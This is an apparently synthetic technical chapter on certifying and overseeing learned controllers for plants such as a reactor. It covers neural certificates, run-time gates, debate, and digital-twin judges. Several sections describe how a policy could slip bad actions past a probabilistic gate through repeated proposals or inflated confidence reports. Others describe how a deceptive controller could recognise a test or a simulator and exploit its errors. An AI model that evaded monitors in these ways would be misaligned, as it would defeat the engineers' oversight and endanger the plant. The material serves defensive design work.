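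The program can check a learned policy for the example reactor in the same way. Between x = 1.9 and x = 2, an action of at least 0.4 is always enough. If the bounds show only that the network's action is at least 0.3, the test is inconclusive, and the program splits the interval at 1.95. In the lower half, an action of at least 0.295 is enough, so that half passes. The program then computes new and usually tighter bounds for the upper half.

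Vertovec and colleagues compared their bound-propagation method with dReal, one of the solvers that Cao and colleagues used, on identical networks. On one network, bound propagation took 1.7 seconds and dReal took 635. On another, bound propagation took 5.8 seconds and dReal took 1,820. dReal ran out of time on two more networks, which bound propagation finished in 25 and 145 seconds. The 145-second case was the largest network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units. The slowest test took 36 minutes and used about three million regions. For Lyapunov functions, Li and colleagues report that their bound-propagation method was 40 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal.

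Vertovec and colleagues verify that in each state, some permitted action keeps the plant safe. Cao and colleagues verify that a particular control rule takes such an action. A learned policy can fail the second test even if the plant passes the first. For example, the reactor has a safe action at x = 2, but a policy that chooses u = 0.3 there does not take it. The first result is weaker, but it is still useful if a run-time gate corrects the policy's action.

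### Certificates that an action is nearly optimal

Some of the operators' doubts about u = 0.2 at x = 1 concerned its quality, which a safety certificate does not address. In the debate over that action, Bob had to name a better one. A prover can instead supply a number that removes the need for Bob.

The number is a price λ per unit of deviation, similar to the electricity price that proved a dispatch was the cheapest. Let y be the next deviation, so that y + 0.5u = 1.05 and the cost used in the debate is y² + 0.5u². Squares are never negative, so for any λ

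y² ≥ λy − λ²/4 and 0.5u² ≥ 0.5λu − λ²/8

Adding these shows that no action can cost less than 1.05λ − 0.375λ². For λ = 1.2 this lower bound is 0.72.

Suppose a network proposes u = 0.8 with λ = 1.2. This action has a cost of 0.7425, which is at most 3.1 per cent above the lowest possible cost, so it passes a 5 per cent test. The action u = 0.2 has a cost of 0.9225, which is 28 per cent above the bound, so it fails. The difference between an action's cost and the bound is a duality gap, and computing it takes a few multiplications.

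Because the bound holds for every λ, a poor choice of λ cannot get a bad action accepted, but it can get a good one rejected. With λ = 0.8, for example, the bound is only 0.6, and even the best action, 0.7, fails the 5 per cent test.

*Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks* (Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli, 2019) applies this idea to model predictive control. As in *Safe and Near-Optimal Policy Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2019), two networks are trained on solutions to many sample problems. One network predicts the best actions and the other predicts the dual variables. During operation, a program evaluates both networks, checks that the actions stay within the limits, and compares their objective value with the bound given by the dual variables. If either check fails, a backup controller takes over.

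The method doesn't solve an optimization problem while the plant runs, so it suits short deadlines. In a simulated vehicle control problem, Zhang and colleagues found that it ran up to 62 times as fast as ordinary optimization on a desktop computer, and up to 10 times as fast on a car's own control unit.

They also prove that, with enough training examples, the backup controller will rarely be needed. For a simple policy with 50 adjustable weights, about 12,600 examples keep the chance of violating the learned conditions below 1 per cent, with a one-in-a-million chance that this guarantee fails. The guarantee holds only if the plant meets the same mix of conditions as in training. If the plant drifts into unfamiliar states, the backup may take over more often, but an action that passes the test is still nearly optimal according to the model.

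The method assumes a linear model. The model's coefficients may change over time, but the controller must be able to predict them perfectly. The cost and limits must also be convex. In a non-convex problem, the lower bound still holds but may be too low to be useful, as with the generator's start-up cost.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs of this kind to oversee powerful AI systems in general. Each system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives an upper bound on the probability that it does not. In the reactor example, the world model is the equation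 for x, the specification is the limit |x| ≤ 2, and the verifier is the four-case check.

Their argument starts from the weakness of tests. OpenAI and outside testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers can also miss a deliberately hidden backdoor, and a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Even when a system isn't deceptive, a test result may not hold if conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without help. This suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but the rate may rise once human drivers become used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The million miles are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent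 chance of completing that distance without a failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers with better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is better evidence for theory in general than for formal proof, because engineers also learned from collapses and tested their materials.

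ARIA, a British government research agency where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. Industrial control is a good place to try it because engineers often have a physical model of the plant and written limits for its temperatures and pressures, while nobody has a comparable model of everything a chatbot's answer might cause.

### Who writes the specification

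A proof can only show that a controller meets the specification someone wrote down. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that harm and causation are hard to define formally. They suggest combining several specifications, or learning a range of them, and want society to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Even the reactor's one-line specification, |x| ≤ 2, is incomplete, because it gives an engineer no grounds to reject a rule that keeps the deviation needlessly large. If the disturbance stays at 0.1, the rule u = 0.2x lets the deviation rise slowly towards 2 and remain there. The certificate is still valid, but the product may be ruined. The simple loop u = x would have held the deviation at about 0.22.

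Debate could help find such omissions before anyone starts on a proof. An opponent would look for a trajectory that meets the specification but that no operator would accept, such as an hour at x = 1.9. People can judge an example like this without understanding the controller. Humans should still control the final wording of the specification, because an AI system that writes both the specification and the proof can choose a statement that is easy to prove but worth little.

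### Whether the model is true

Certificates also depend on the model. With the clogged pipes, where full cooling lowers the deviation by only 0.15 per second, the rule u = 0.2x gives a next deviation of 1.02x + w. Despite the proof, the worst disturbance then pushes a reactor that starts at the target out of its safe set in 17 seconds.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want world models to cover more possibilities than will really occur. An engineer could ask for a proof that holds for a range of cooling strengths. The simple loop u = x keeps the reactor safe for every value from 0.2 to 0.5, while u = 0.2x has no margin, because its worst case already ends on the limit. Some LLM2Cert problems likewise require one certificate that holds for every value of an uncertain parameter. A wider range protects against more surprises but rules out more controllers, and someone still has to measure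 whether the real plant lies within it.

### Whether proofs reach the scale of a plant

Size is the most immediate obstacle. If a program divides the range of each state variable into ten parts, two variables give 100 regions and ten variables give ten billion. Splitting only the difficult regions helps, but the slowest test by Vertovec and colleagues still needed about three million regions. The formal proofs in LLM2Cert avoid this division, but the largest problems had ten variables, and the system solved only 8 of the 14 new problems.

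Published benchmarks can make the methods seem more advanced than they are. Cao and colleagues collected 233 candidate problems from earlier work, of which 29 had five or more variables. They then removed duplicates, close variants and problems whose extra variables were unconnected or otherwise trivial, which left only 7 of the 29.

Linear models are much easier to certify. Their Lyapunov functions can be quadratic, and an ordinary computer can check one for several hundred variables almost instantly, using a standard test on two matrices. Systems made of many identical units can reuse certificates, as in the platoon of 300 vehicles. A refinery with several hundred measurements, strong nonlinearities and few identical units has neither advantage. Its engineers can still try to certify a simple fallback controller on a small model of the variables that matter most for safety, and leave the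 learned policy uncertified as long as something can overrule it in time.

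## Checking every action while the plant runs

Engineers who install an uncertified policy usually rely on a run-time gate to overrule it. The gate is a trusted program between the controller and the actuators, and it repeats these steps in every control cycle:

1. It works out from the latest measurements which states the plant could be in.
2. It calculates the admissible actions, those after which the plant can still be kept safe whatever the disturbance.
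3. It passes on the controller's proposal if that is admissible. Otherwise, it corrects the proposal or hands control to the fallback controller.

For the example reactor, step 2 takes one line because it uses the same condition as the certificate, that u must be at least 2.1x − 3.8. At x = 2, the gate admits any action from 0.4 to 1. It rejects 0.3, which could raise x to 2.05.

To certify a policy, the engineer has to check its action in every state before installing it. The gate checks only one action in one state, so it doesn't need access to the policy's network.

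### Simplex, filters and shields

Gates differ mainly in how they respond to a bad proposal. Suppose the policy proposes 0.3 at x = 2. In the Simplex architecture, pioneered by Lui Sha, the gate switches to the fallback controller. If that is the loop u = x, the reactor gets full cooling, and the loop stays in control until the temperature is well within its limits. A barrier-function filter instead changes 0.3 to 0.4, the nearest admissible action, and leaves the policy in control. Shields apply the same idea to systems with a finite number of states. They can also enforce rules about sequences, such as starting the feed pump only after the cooling has run for ten seconds.

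*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the disadvantages of each design. A filter interferes less than a Simplex gate, but near the limit, small fluctuations can switch its corrections on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators. The filter also solves an optimization problem every cycle, which is quick if the action enters the plant's equations linearly. Otherwise the computing time is hard to bound, and the problem may have no solution within the actuators' limits. A Simplex gate can use a region calculated in advance, but if that region is too small, the gate switches to the fallback earlier than necessary.

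### Why the gate needs a certified fallback

With clogged pipes, full cooling can hold the reactor only within |x| ≤ 1. Even with the right equation for the clogged pipes, a gate that checked only the next second would allow every valve setting at x = 1.5, where full cooling can no longer hold the reactor. Above about x = 1.95, it would reject every setting.

The gate should instead admit an action only if the next state lies within |x| ≤ 1, where the fallback controller can take over. Without a certified fallback, the gate has no basis for admitting an action and nothing to apply when it rejects one.

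The fallback also has to keep working when the policy fails. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore recommends that the safety case for a Simplex design examine shared sensors, power supplies, processors and timing. A second copy of the same software offers little protection. *GURU* (2026), which applies the Simplex pattern to a hierarchy of AI agents, notes that the main concern about simultaneous failures in digital nuclear instrumentation is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs.

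### A gate on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues built a Simplex gate for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. The gate had two fallback controllers, one faster and the other slower but able to recover from more situations. Before operation, a program calculated the errors in position and heading from which each fallback provably returns the robot to the path. This took about 100 minutes per fallback. During operation, the gate predicts where the proposed action will take the robot and looks up whether a fallback could recover from there.

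Over 81,749 cycles on the real robot, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds. A check this fast could keep up with the regulatory loops of a process plant. For a tokamak controller that acts 10,000 times a second, the average check would still fit in the 0.1 milliseconds between actions, but the slowest would take as long as 41 control actions.

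Model error was a bigger problem than speed. To simulate a fault, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering commands. In 4,000 runs simulated with the equations used in the proofs, predicting one control period ahead kept the robot within 0.98 metres of its path. On the real robot, with the same prediction horizon, the largest deviations ranged from 5.4 to 11.4 metres, depending on the path and the fallback. Those equations leave out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration.

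Predicting ten periods ahead was enough with either fallback alone, but when the gate could switch between the two, the robot broke the one-metre limit in 3 of 43 interventions. With 15 periods, it never strayed more than 0.68 metres. This margin came from experiments, so the real robot's safety depends on tests as well as proofs.

The gate, predicting 12 periods ahead, also supervised a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, with about one brief intervention per run.

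### Repeated proposals

A gate should also let engineers retrain or replace the policy without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical draft without experiments, works out when this is justified and shows that a common type of gate does not qualify.

This type of gate tests each proposed action separately, for example with a randomised simulation or a learned critic, and has a known error rate. Suppose it wrongly admits 5 per cent of bad actions. At x = 2, a policy trained to save water proposes 0.30 and adds 0.01 after each rejection, up to 0.39, and all ten of these actions are bad. If the errors are independent, the probability that the gate admits at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. With 50 bad proposals, it rises to about 0.92.

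The increase depends on how the errors are related. If the test is wrong about all the actions or none, the probability stays at 5 per cent. If it is never wrong about more than one of them, the probability is 50 per cent after ten tries and 100 per cent after 20. This can happen even when the policy is not hostile, because many planners routinely generate several candidates or try again after a rejection.

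The remedy is to certify the whole set of admissible actions before the policy chooses. The gate then has to keep the probability that the set contains any bad action low. Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible policy, the probability of carrying out a bad proposal equals the probability that the set contains a bad action. A bad proposal can be carried out only if it is in the set, and if the set does contain a bad action, a policy that knew the true state could always choose it. In the reactor, the set at x = 2 runs from 0.4 to 1, so if a policy proposes fifty values below 0.4, the gate rejects all fifty.

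Over a whole period of operation, the probability of leaving the safe set is at most

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … ) + η

Here Γ is the probability that the gate's range of possible states ever misses the true state. Each ε is the probability that the gate miscalculates the set at that step, and η is the risk that remains in the proof for the fallback. The middle term grows quickly. With an error probability of 0.1 per cent per second, the bound reaches 100 per cent in less than 17 minutes and no longer guarantees anything.

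Wan and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the set with a fixed procedure, without random sampling. This makes every ε zero and leaves the state estimate as the only statistical part of the gate. The estimate has to be right about all the measurements at once. If 13 independent ranges each contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, all 13 do so only 51 per cent of the time.

The guarantee holds only if the policy has no other route to the actuators and cannot loosen the check through what it reports. For example, if the gate waived the check whenever the policy reported high confidence, a bad policy could get any action through by always reporting high confidence.

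These results assume we already have a rule for which actions are admissible in each state. Finding that rule is easy for the reactor, but for a large nonlinear plant it is as hard as finding a certificate.

### When two states look alike

If the thermometer may be wrong by up to 0.2, a reading of 1.8 could mean that x is 2.0, so the gate must require an action of at least 0.4. With a perfect thermometer, the gate could allow any action of at least −0.02 at the same reading.

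Wan and colleagues prove a limit on every gate. Suppose the thermometer's error is constant but unknown. The thermometer reads 1.8 both for a reactor at 1.6 with an error of +0.2 and for a reactor at 2.0 with an error of −0.2. Normal cooling, u = 0, is safe for the first reactor but could take the second to 2.2. The gate receives the same information in both cases, so if it admits normal cooling 90 per cent of the time at 1.6, it admits it just as often at 2.0.

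The readings may also differ slightly between the two states. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any pattern of readings. It is 0 if the readings cannot tell the states apart and 1 if they always can. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the probability that the gate's set contains a bad action in the hotter state, and β is the probability that the gate refuses normal cooling in the cooler one. If δ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, α is at least 0.6. A more capable policy or judge working from the same readings cannot get around this limit, but a better sensor can raise δ.

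The gate can still keep the plant safe by admitting only actions that are safe in every possible state, here those from 0.4 to 1. It can also use prior information to rule out some states. A reading of 2.1 alone would allow x to be 2.3, but if the gate has kept the reactor in its safe set so far, x is at most 2, and an action of 0.4 is still enough.

Sometimes no action is safe in every possible state. If the thermometer fails completely, x could be anywhere from −2 to 2. The gate would need an action of at least 0.4 in case the reactor is hot and at most −0.4 in case it is cold. No action meets both limits, so the gate has to hand over to the fallback, which cannot depend on the same thermometer. The fallback might shut off the feed, if engineers have shown that this is safe at any temperature in the range.

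### Checking certificates during operation

A gate can use a neural certificate to decide which actions to allow, but verifying the certificate for every state may take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that verifies it only for states the plant may soon enter. At each step, the monitor calculates all the states the plant could reach within a set time under any permitted action. If any of these are unsafe, it checks the certificate along the reachable part of its boundary. If that check fails, the fallback takes over.

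If observations arrive every d seconds and the fallback needs h seconds of warning, each check must finish within d seconds and cover the next 2d + h seconds. One interval passes while the check runs and another before the next result arrives, which leaves the fallback its full h seconds. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a fallback that needs one second, each check must cover the next 1.2 seconds.

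Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulation of one satellite approaching another. A conventional verifier had failed to finish checking one of the certificates, a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, within two hours. The monitor found violations in that certificate during operation. The control interval was 100 milliseconds, and the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per check on average, even when checking 20 seconds ahead.

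Looking further ahead uncovered more faults. For a certificate known to be invalid, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a four-second horizon and in 181 with a 20-second horizon. Some of these warnings may concern states that the satellite would never have reached. The reported times are averages, but the guarantee requires every check to finish on time, and checks can take longer near the certificate's boundary, where the fallback has the least time to act.

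A valid certificate can also become invalid when the plant changes. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, detect this with a running bet against the certificate. They use a barrier, a measure of danger whose expected value never rises if the certificate is valid. The monitor starts with a score of 1. At each step it chooses a stake, then multiplies the score by a factor above 1 if the barrier has risen and below 1 if it has fallen. If the certificate is valid, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, however long the run is. If the plant has changed so that the score grows by 10 per cent per step, it passes 20 after 32 steps.

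In a test with a learned robot policy, this monitoring took 0.43 milliseconds per step and reduced the number of unsafe runs when an alarm triggered a preset intervention. An alarm means the certificate no longer matches the plant's behaviour. A plant can approach its limit without triggering an alarm, so the monitor cannot replace a gate. In the reactor, the monitor might detect clogging pipes.

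### The cost of unnecessary rejections

A cautious gate can make a plant safe but almost useless. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car whose learned controller had missed an obstacle in the next lane. The gate detected the obstacle but had no information about lanes, so it often braked to a stop, and the car completed only 1 of 10 runs. When the gate could use a learned lane detector, the car completed 7 of 10. The car had no collisions in either case.

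Using a learned component in a trusted gate is risky. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the component neither feeds nor depends on the function whose errors the gate guards against, which in their case is obstacle detection. By this rule, the reactor's gate should not use a learned temperature estimate that the policy also uses. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, however, the lane and obstacle detectors were part of the same end-to-end driving model, so their independence is questionable. The researchers also assumed that the lane detector was correct.

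Their gate can also send the controller the constraint that its proposed action violated and allow one new proposal before the fallback takes over. The method assumes that its check never accepts a bad action, unlike the test with a 5 per cent error rate, so the retry adds no risk. In a simulator whose planner could use this feedback, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its own lane. In a similar test in another simulator, where the gate could only brake, the car completed none, but the planner was also different.

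### What a gate does not oversee

A gate prevents the plant from leaving its safe set within a known horizon, to the extent that the gate's model of the plant is correct. It does not address many of the operators' other worries about a learned controller.

Suppose a policy applies full cooling whenever the reactor is above its target and minimum cooling whenever it is below. The deviation never exceeds 0.6, and any valve setting is safe within that range, so the gate admits every action. But the valve swings from one end of its range to the other every few seconds and will soon wear out.

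The gate can also miss slow changes. If it looks only ten minutes ahead, it will not detect that the cooling-water tank will be empty by the evening. Like a certificate, the gate depends on the accuracy of its model, so somebody has to update its equation if the pipes clog. Engineers can add limits on valve movement or water use, but only for problems they have thought of. The gate also cannot check whether the policy is pursuing the right objective.

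### Debate as the gate

A debate could, in principle, decide which proposals to admit. It is too slow for the regulatory loops and the protection layer, but at supervisory control and above, the plant can often keep its old setpoint while the debate runs. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a similar check for cloud computing, where a quorum must certify each infrastructure change that an AI agent proposes. This gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but according to the paper, the assurance that a change is correct is probabilistic and depends on calibration.

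A debate that judges one proposal at a time is also vulnerable to repeated proposals. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 still got almost 10 per cent of questions wrong after hearing a debate. If debates approved 10 per cent of bad setpoints and their errors were independent, the chance of approving at least one of ten bad setpoints would be 65 per cent. A debater that learned which arguments persuade the judge could get bad setpoints approved more often.

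Another difficulty is that the arguments may come from the same AI system that proposed the setpoint. The theorem by Wan and colleagues then applies only if the gate's error bound holds whatever the system argues. Debate experiments fall well short of showing this, because they measure a judge's accuracy only against particular debaters.

Both difficulties matter less for safety if the debate can only choose among actions that a program has already certified. In the reactor, a program could enforce the setpoint limits described earlier, and a debate could choose among the permitted setpoints. A wrong verdict could then waste water or spoil a batch, but not endanger the reactor. This arrangement suits supervisory control and dispatch, and it uses debate for questions about waste, wear and objectives that the program doesn't settle.

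Debate can also help engineers choose the gate's limits, as it can with the specification for a proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar role for large AI models. The models would help draft specifications, which others would check independently, and a Simplex gate with a verified fallback would protect the plant while it runs.

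For some slow decisions, such as whether to postpone a pump's maintenance by a week, no program can calculate the admissible set, so a debate might have to be the main gate. The plant's owner can then limit how many proposals the planner makes. If the debate admits 10 per cent of bad proposals and the planner gets two tries, the probability of admitting a bad one is at most 20 per cent, however the errors are related.

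## Simulators and digital twins as judges

For slow decisions like postponing a pump's maintenance, the plant's owner can also use a simulator as the judge. A program runs a model of the plant forward under the proposed action and accepts the proposal if the predicted outcome is good enough. The model may be a digital twin, a simulation of that particular plant that engineers keep up to date with measurements from the plant, so that the prediction starts from its present state.

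A simulator can work out consequences that people cannot. An operator may know that closing a valve raises a pressure, but not how it will affect ten connected vessels half an hour later. Engineers can also simulate a fault that nobody would cause on purpose, try an action, and compare the result with doing nothing. Persuasive arguments can sway a human judge or a language model, but they do not affect a simulator's output.

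In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to check a language model's responses to faults. If the simulation showed that a proposed action would fail, the language model received the result and tried again. On a simulated module with four tanks and a pump, the system found effective responses to a clogged pipe after a few revisions. Gill and colleagues also call for a time limit, after which an operator or a preset safety system takes over.

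### OperAItor

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares a digital twin with other judges in a much larger experiment. It simulates a hypothetical plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then purifies the acetone in a distillation column. The plant model has 113 variables, eight feedback loops, 22 alarms, and 11 protective interlocks that work independently of the controllers.

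Ten of the 20 fault scenarios had a single fault, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a loss of cooling in the condenser, and the other ten combined two or three faults. Faults that would stop the plant lasted at least ten minutes past the point when it would have stopped, so an agent could not succeed by waiting. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

In each scenario, a statistical monitor detected the fault and a diagnosis step ranked its possible causes. A language model then proposed up to three commands, such as a new setpoint, a lower feed rate or starting a standby pump. It could not override the interlocks. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of validating its proposals:

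1. **No validation.** The plant receives the first proposal that the control system can carry out.
2. **Language-model judge.** A second call to the same model reviews the proposal against written criteria.
3. **Digital twin.** A simulation predicts the next 30 minutes. If no proposal restores normal operation, the best one still goes ahead if it beats doing nothing.
4. **Deterministic checks.** Fixed rules test whether the proposal cites genuine measurements, names the hazard, and follows the plant's procedures and limits of authority. They do not predict the action's effects.
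5. **Checks and projection.** The same rules apply, and a 30-minute simulation must also show that the action keeps the plant within its protective limits and does not cut its safety margin much below that of doing nothing.

The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios, with one run per scenario and 500 runs in total. GPT-5 nano appears twice. In the first row, it could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, each model made a new decision only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure. The first row also used a different diagnosis method, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

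| Model | No validation | Language-model judge | Digital twin | Checks only | Checks and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The language-model judge did worse than no validation in two of the five rows and better in only one. When it made repeated decisions, it approved some proposals that led to stops and rejected others that might have saved the plant. Since the judge was the same model as the proposer, it may have shared the proposer's mistakes.

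The drum leak shows why it helps to simulate an action before taking it. Without validation, GPT-5 nano lowered the setpoint for the leaking drum's liquid level. The control loop therefore drew off even more liquid, and the plant stopped at minute 23, half the 46 minutes it would have lasted without an agent. With the twin validating its actions, the agent instead lowered the feed rate and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column, which reduced the demand for liquid from the drum. The plant kept running until the leak ended. Adding information to the prompt did not reliably prevent such mistakes. In several extra trials, models kept increasing the flow out of a draining drum even though they had the relevant data.

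The results for Llama 3.2 3B are harder to explain, because deterministic checks, which predict nothing, did better than a perfect forecast. A judge can only approve actions that the model proposes, and in the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama took no action at all without validation. With the deterministic checks, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The checks require a structured record for each action, and filling it in may have guided the model to a useful command. Vyas and Mercangöz therefore credit the whole configuration, including its prompts and feedback, rather than the checks alone. Small differences could also be due to chance, since each scenario was run only once.

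The reported savings are up to 265,000 dollars, but about 90 per cent of the loss without an agent comes from an assumed charge of 20,000 dollars per stop. In a separate analysis of four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no single permitted action would keep the plant within its limits, so the correct verdict was to call for help.

Two conditions made the experiment much easier than real operation. First, the twin matched the plant exactly, with the same equations and the same internal state, including the faults. The simpler diagnosis method ranked a true fault first in only 14 of the 20 scenarios, but the twin did not depend on the diagnosis. In a real plant, someone would have to estimate the size of a leak from measurements before the twin could include it.

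Second, the plant's clock was paused while the agents and judges deliberated. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant shuts down 6.9 minutes later. With Mistral 7B, a decision checked by the twin took 6.75 minutes on average, which in a running plant would leave the standby pump almost no time to take effect. GPT-5 nano needed about two minutes with the twin, most of it for the simulations.

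### A small error near a limit

When the model is wrong, the example reactor shows how little error it takes to make a verdict unsafe. In the twin, the deviation x grows by a factor of 1.05 a second at normal cooling, so the action u = 0.4 at x = 2 leads to 2.0 at worst. Suppose the real factor is 1.15. The worst case is then

1.15 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.2

which is outside the safe set. A safe check would have to demand u = 0.8, twice as much cooling as the twin calls for. Even if full cooling starts immediately afterwards, the worst disturbances keep the reactor outside the safe set for another two seconds.

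The same error is harmless near the target. At x = 0.1, it changes the prediction by 0.01, a tenth of the largest disturbance, so an engineer who compared the twin with the plant during normal operation would find good agreement.

Optimization tends to favour policies for which the twin's error matters. The rule u = 0.2x uses less water than u = x for the same deviation, and in the twin it keeps the reactor in the safe set forever. In the real reactor, the next deviation under this rule is 1.05x + w, and the worst disturbances push the reactor out of the safe set in 15 seconds. The more cautious rule u = x gives 0.65x + w and never lets the deviation settle above about 0.29. Training that rewards low water use will move towards u = 0.2x, because that rule has no drawback in the twin.

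### Choosing the best of many scores

Choosing the policy with the highest score also tends to select an overestimate when the twin's errors are random. Suppose engineers score 1,000 equally good policies in the twin, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The top policy will be the one with the largest overestimate, and its score will be about 3.2 above the true value on average.

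The overestimate grows slowly with the number of policies, from about 1.0 standard deviation for four policies to 2.5 for 100 and 4.9 for a million. Longer simulations average out the randomness within the twin but repeat its mistakes about the plant, so they do not remove the overestimate. In OperAItor, the twin compared up to four proposals per decision. An imperfect twin could have overestimated the winner's performance by about one standard deviation, but OperAItor avoided this error because its twin was an exact copy of the plant.

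Selection can still find better policies. If the true quality of the 1,000 policies also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores about 4.6 above the average. Half of that is real improvement and half is error. The owner should therefore not trust the winner's score, especially if it is meant to show that a safety limit holds.

Reinforcement learning searches more thoroughly than picking from a list does, because each round of training starts from whatever worked in the last. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

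### Innocent, exploited and deliberately sought errors

Model errors differ in how a controller encounters them. An innocent error is a mismatch that the plant runs into during normal operation. An exploited error is one that the policy learned to use in training because doing so raised its score, even though the policy has no concept of a simulator. A capable controller might also use errors knowingly, by working out where the twin is wrong and acting in those regions, or by behaving well only when it recognises the twin.

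Innocent errors in simulators and digital twins are well documented. For example, the delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues strayed much further from its path in reality than in simulation. Scarce data can also cause errors. Engineers who calibrate a twin of a biopharmaceutical process often have no more than 10 to 20 samples, according to *Digital Twin Calibration with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025).

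Most evidence of exploited simulator errors comes from benchmarks. Dann and colleagues trained policies entirely inside a conventionally learned simulator, then tested them in the environment it was meant to copy. The policies failed in three of four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, controlling a pendulum and moving a two-jointed arm to a target. The "real" environment was also a simulation, so these results show how learned models fail under optimization but not how often they fail in plants.

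There is much less evidence that controllers knowingly seek out a simulator's errors. No experiment seems to have tested for this in a plant controller. The concern rests on the argument by Dalrymple and colleagues that a deceptive system could recognise a test. This would not be difficult in the reactor, since a controller that estimated the growth factor from a few dozen measurements could tell 1.05 from 1.15.

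Comparing a simulator with plant data finds many errors that the optimization hasn't exploited. Repeating the optimization with fresh plant data can expose errors that it has exploited, because the same incentive leads to the same weak spots. A controller that deliberately looked for errors could avoid the places engineers had checked, so only a guarantee that holds for every possible policy would cover such a controller.

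### Penalties for uncertainty

The simplest remedy is to lower a policy's score when it visits states where the twin is unreliable. Engineers can estimate reliability by running several plausible twins and comparing their predictions. For example, three twins of the reactor with growth factors of 1.05, 1.10 and 1.15 differ by 0.2 at x = 2 but only by 0.01 at x = 0.1. A penalty proportional to this difference would keep the policy near the target.

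In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) compared their own method with SPiDR, a method of this kind. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit in all three simulated environments but earned less reward than their method. It also needed a penalty tuned separately to each environment, which is difficult before anyone has tried the policy on the plant.

Zheng and colleagues use the uncertainty to penalize actions during training and to select the next experiment on the physical system, so that scarce experiments go where the twin's errors affect the policy most. They prove that the policy eventually becomes optimal for the physical system, assuming that the twin's equations have the right form and only the parameters are unknown. In numerical experiments with up to 40 unknown parameters, their method did better than choosing experiments at random and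 better than a standard statistical alternative.

That assumption is also the weak point of comparing several twins. If none of the three reactor twins allows for clogged pipes, they all make the same wrong prediction about the effect of full cooling, so the penalty for disagreement is zero and the engineer gets no warning.

### An adversary that looks for the largest gap

Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against an opponent. Let V(π) be the total reward that policy π earns, with later rewards counting less. The opponent looks for the policy with the largest gap

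| V(π) in the plant − V(π) in the twin |

and the twin learns to make that largest gap as small as possible. This objective allows a twin to ignore irrelevant details. Their example is a television showing static in the background, which would count heavily in an ordinary measure of prediction error but has no effect on any policy's reward.

Small errors in a digital twin can lead to large errors in how it scores a policy. Suppose each step's reward counts 1 per cent less than the one before. If the twin's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.1 per cent, one bound allows it to misjudge a policy by up to a tenth of the highest possible total reward. If they are off by 1 per cent, the bound covers the whole range of possible totals and so gives no information.

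Comparing all policies directly is impractical, so the opponent is a reinforcement learning policy whose reward at each step is the twin's prediction error. Dann and colleagues prove that the largest gap is at most a constant times the total error the best such opponent can accumulate. In each round, the opponent collects new data where the error is high, and the twin trains on that data.

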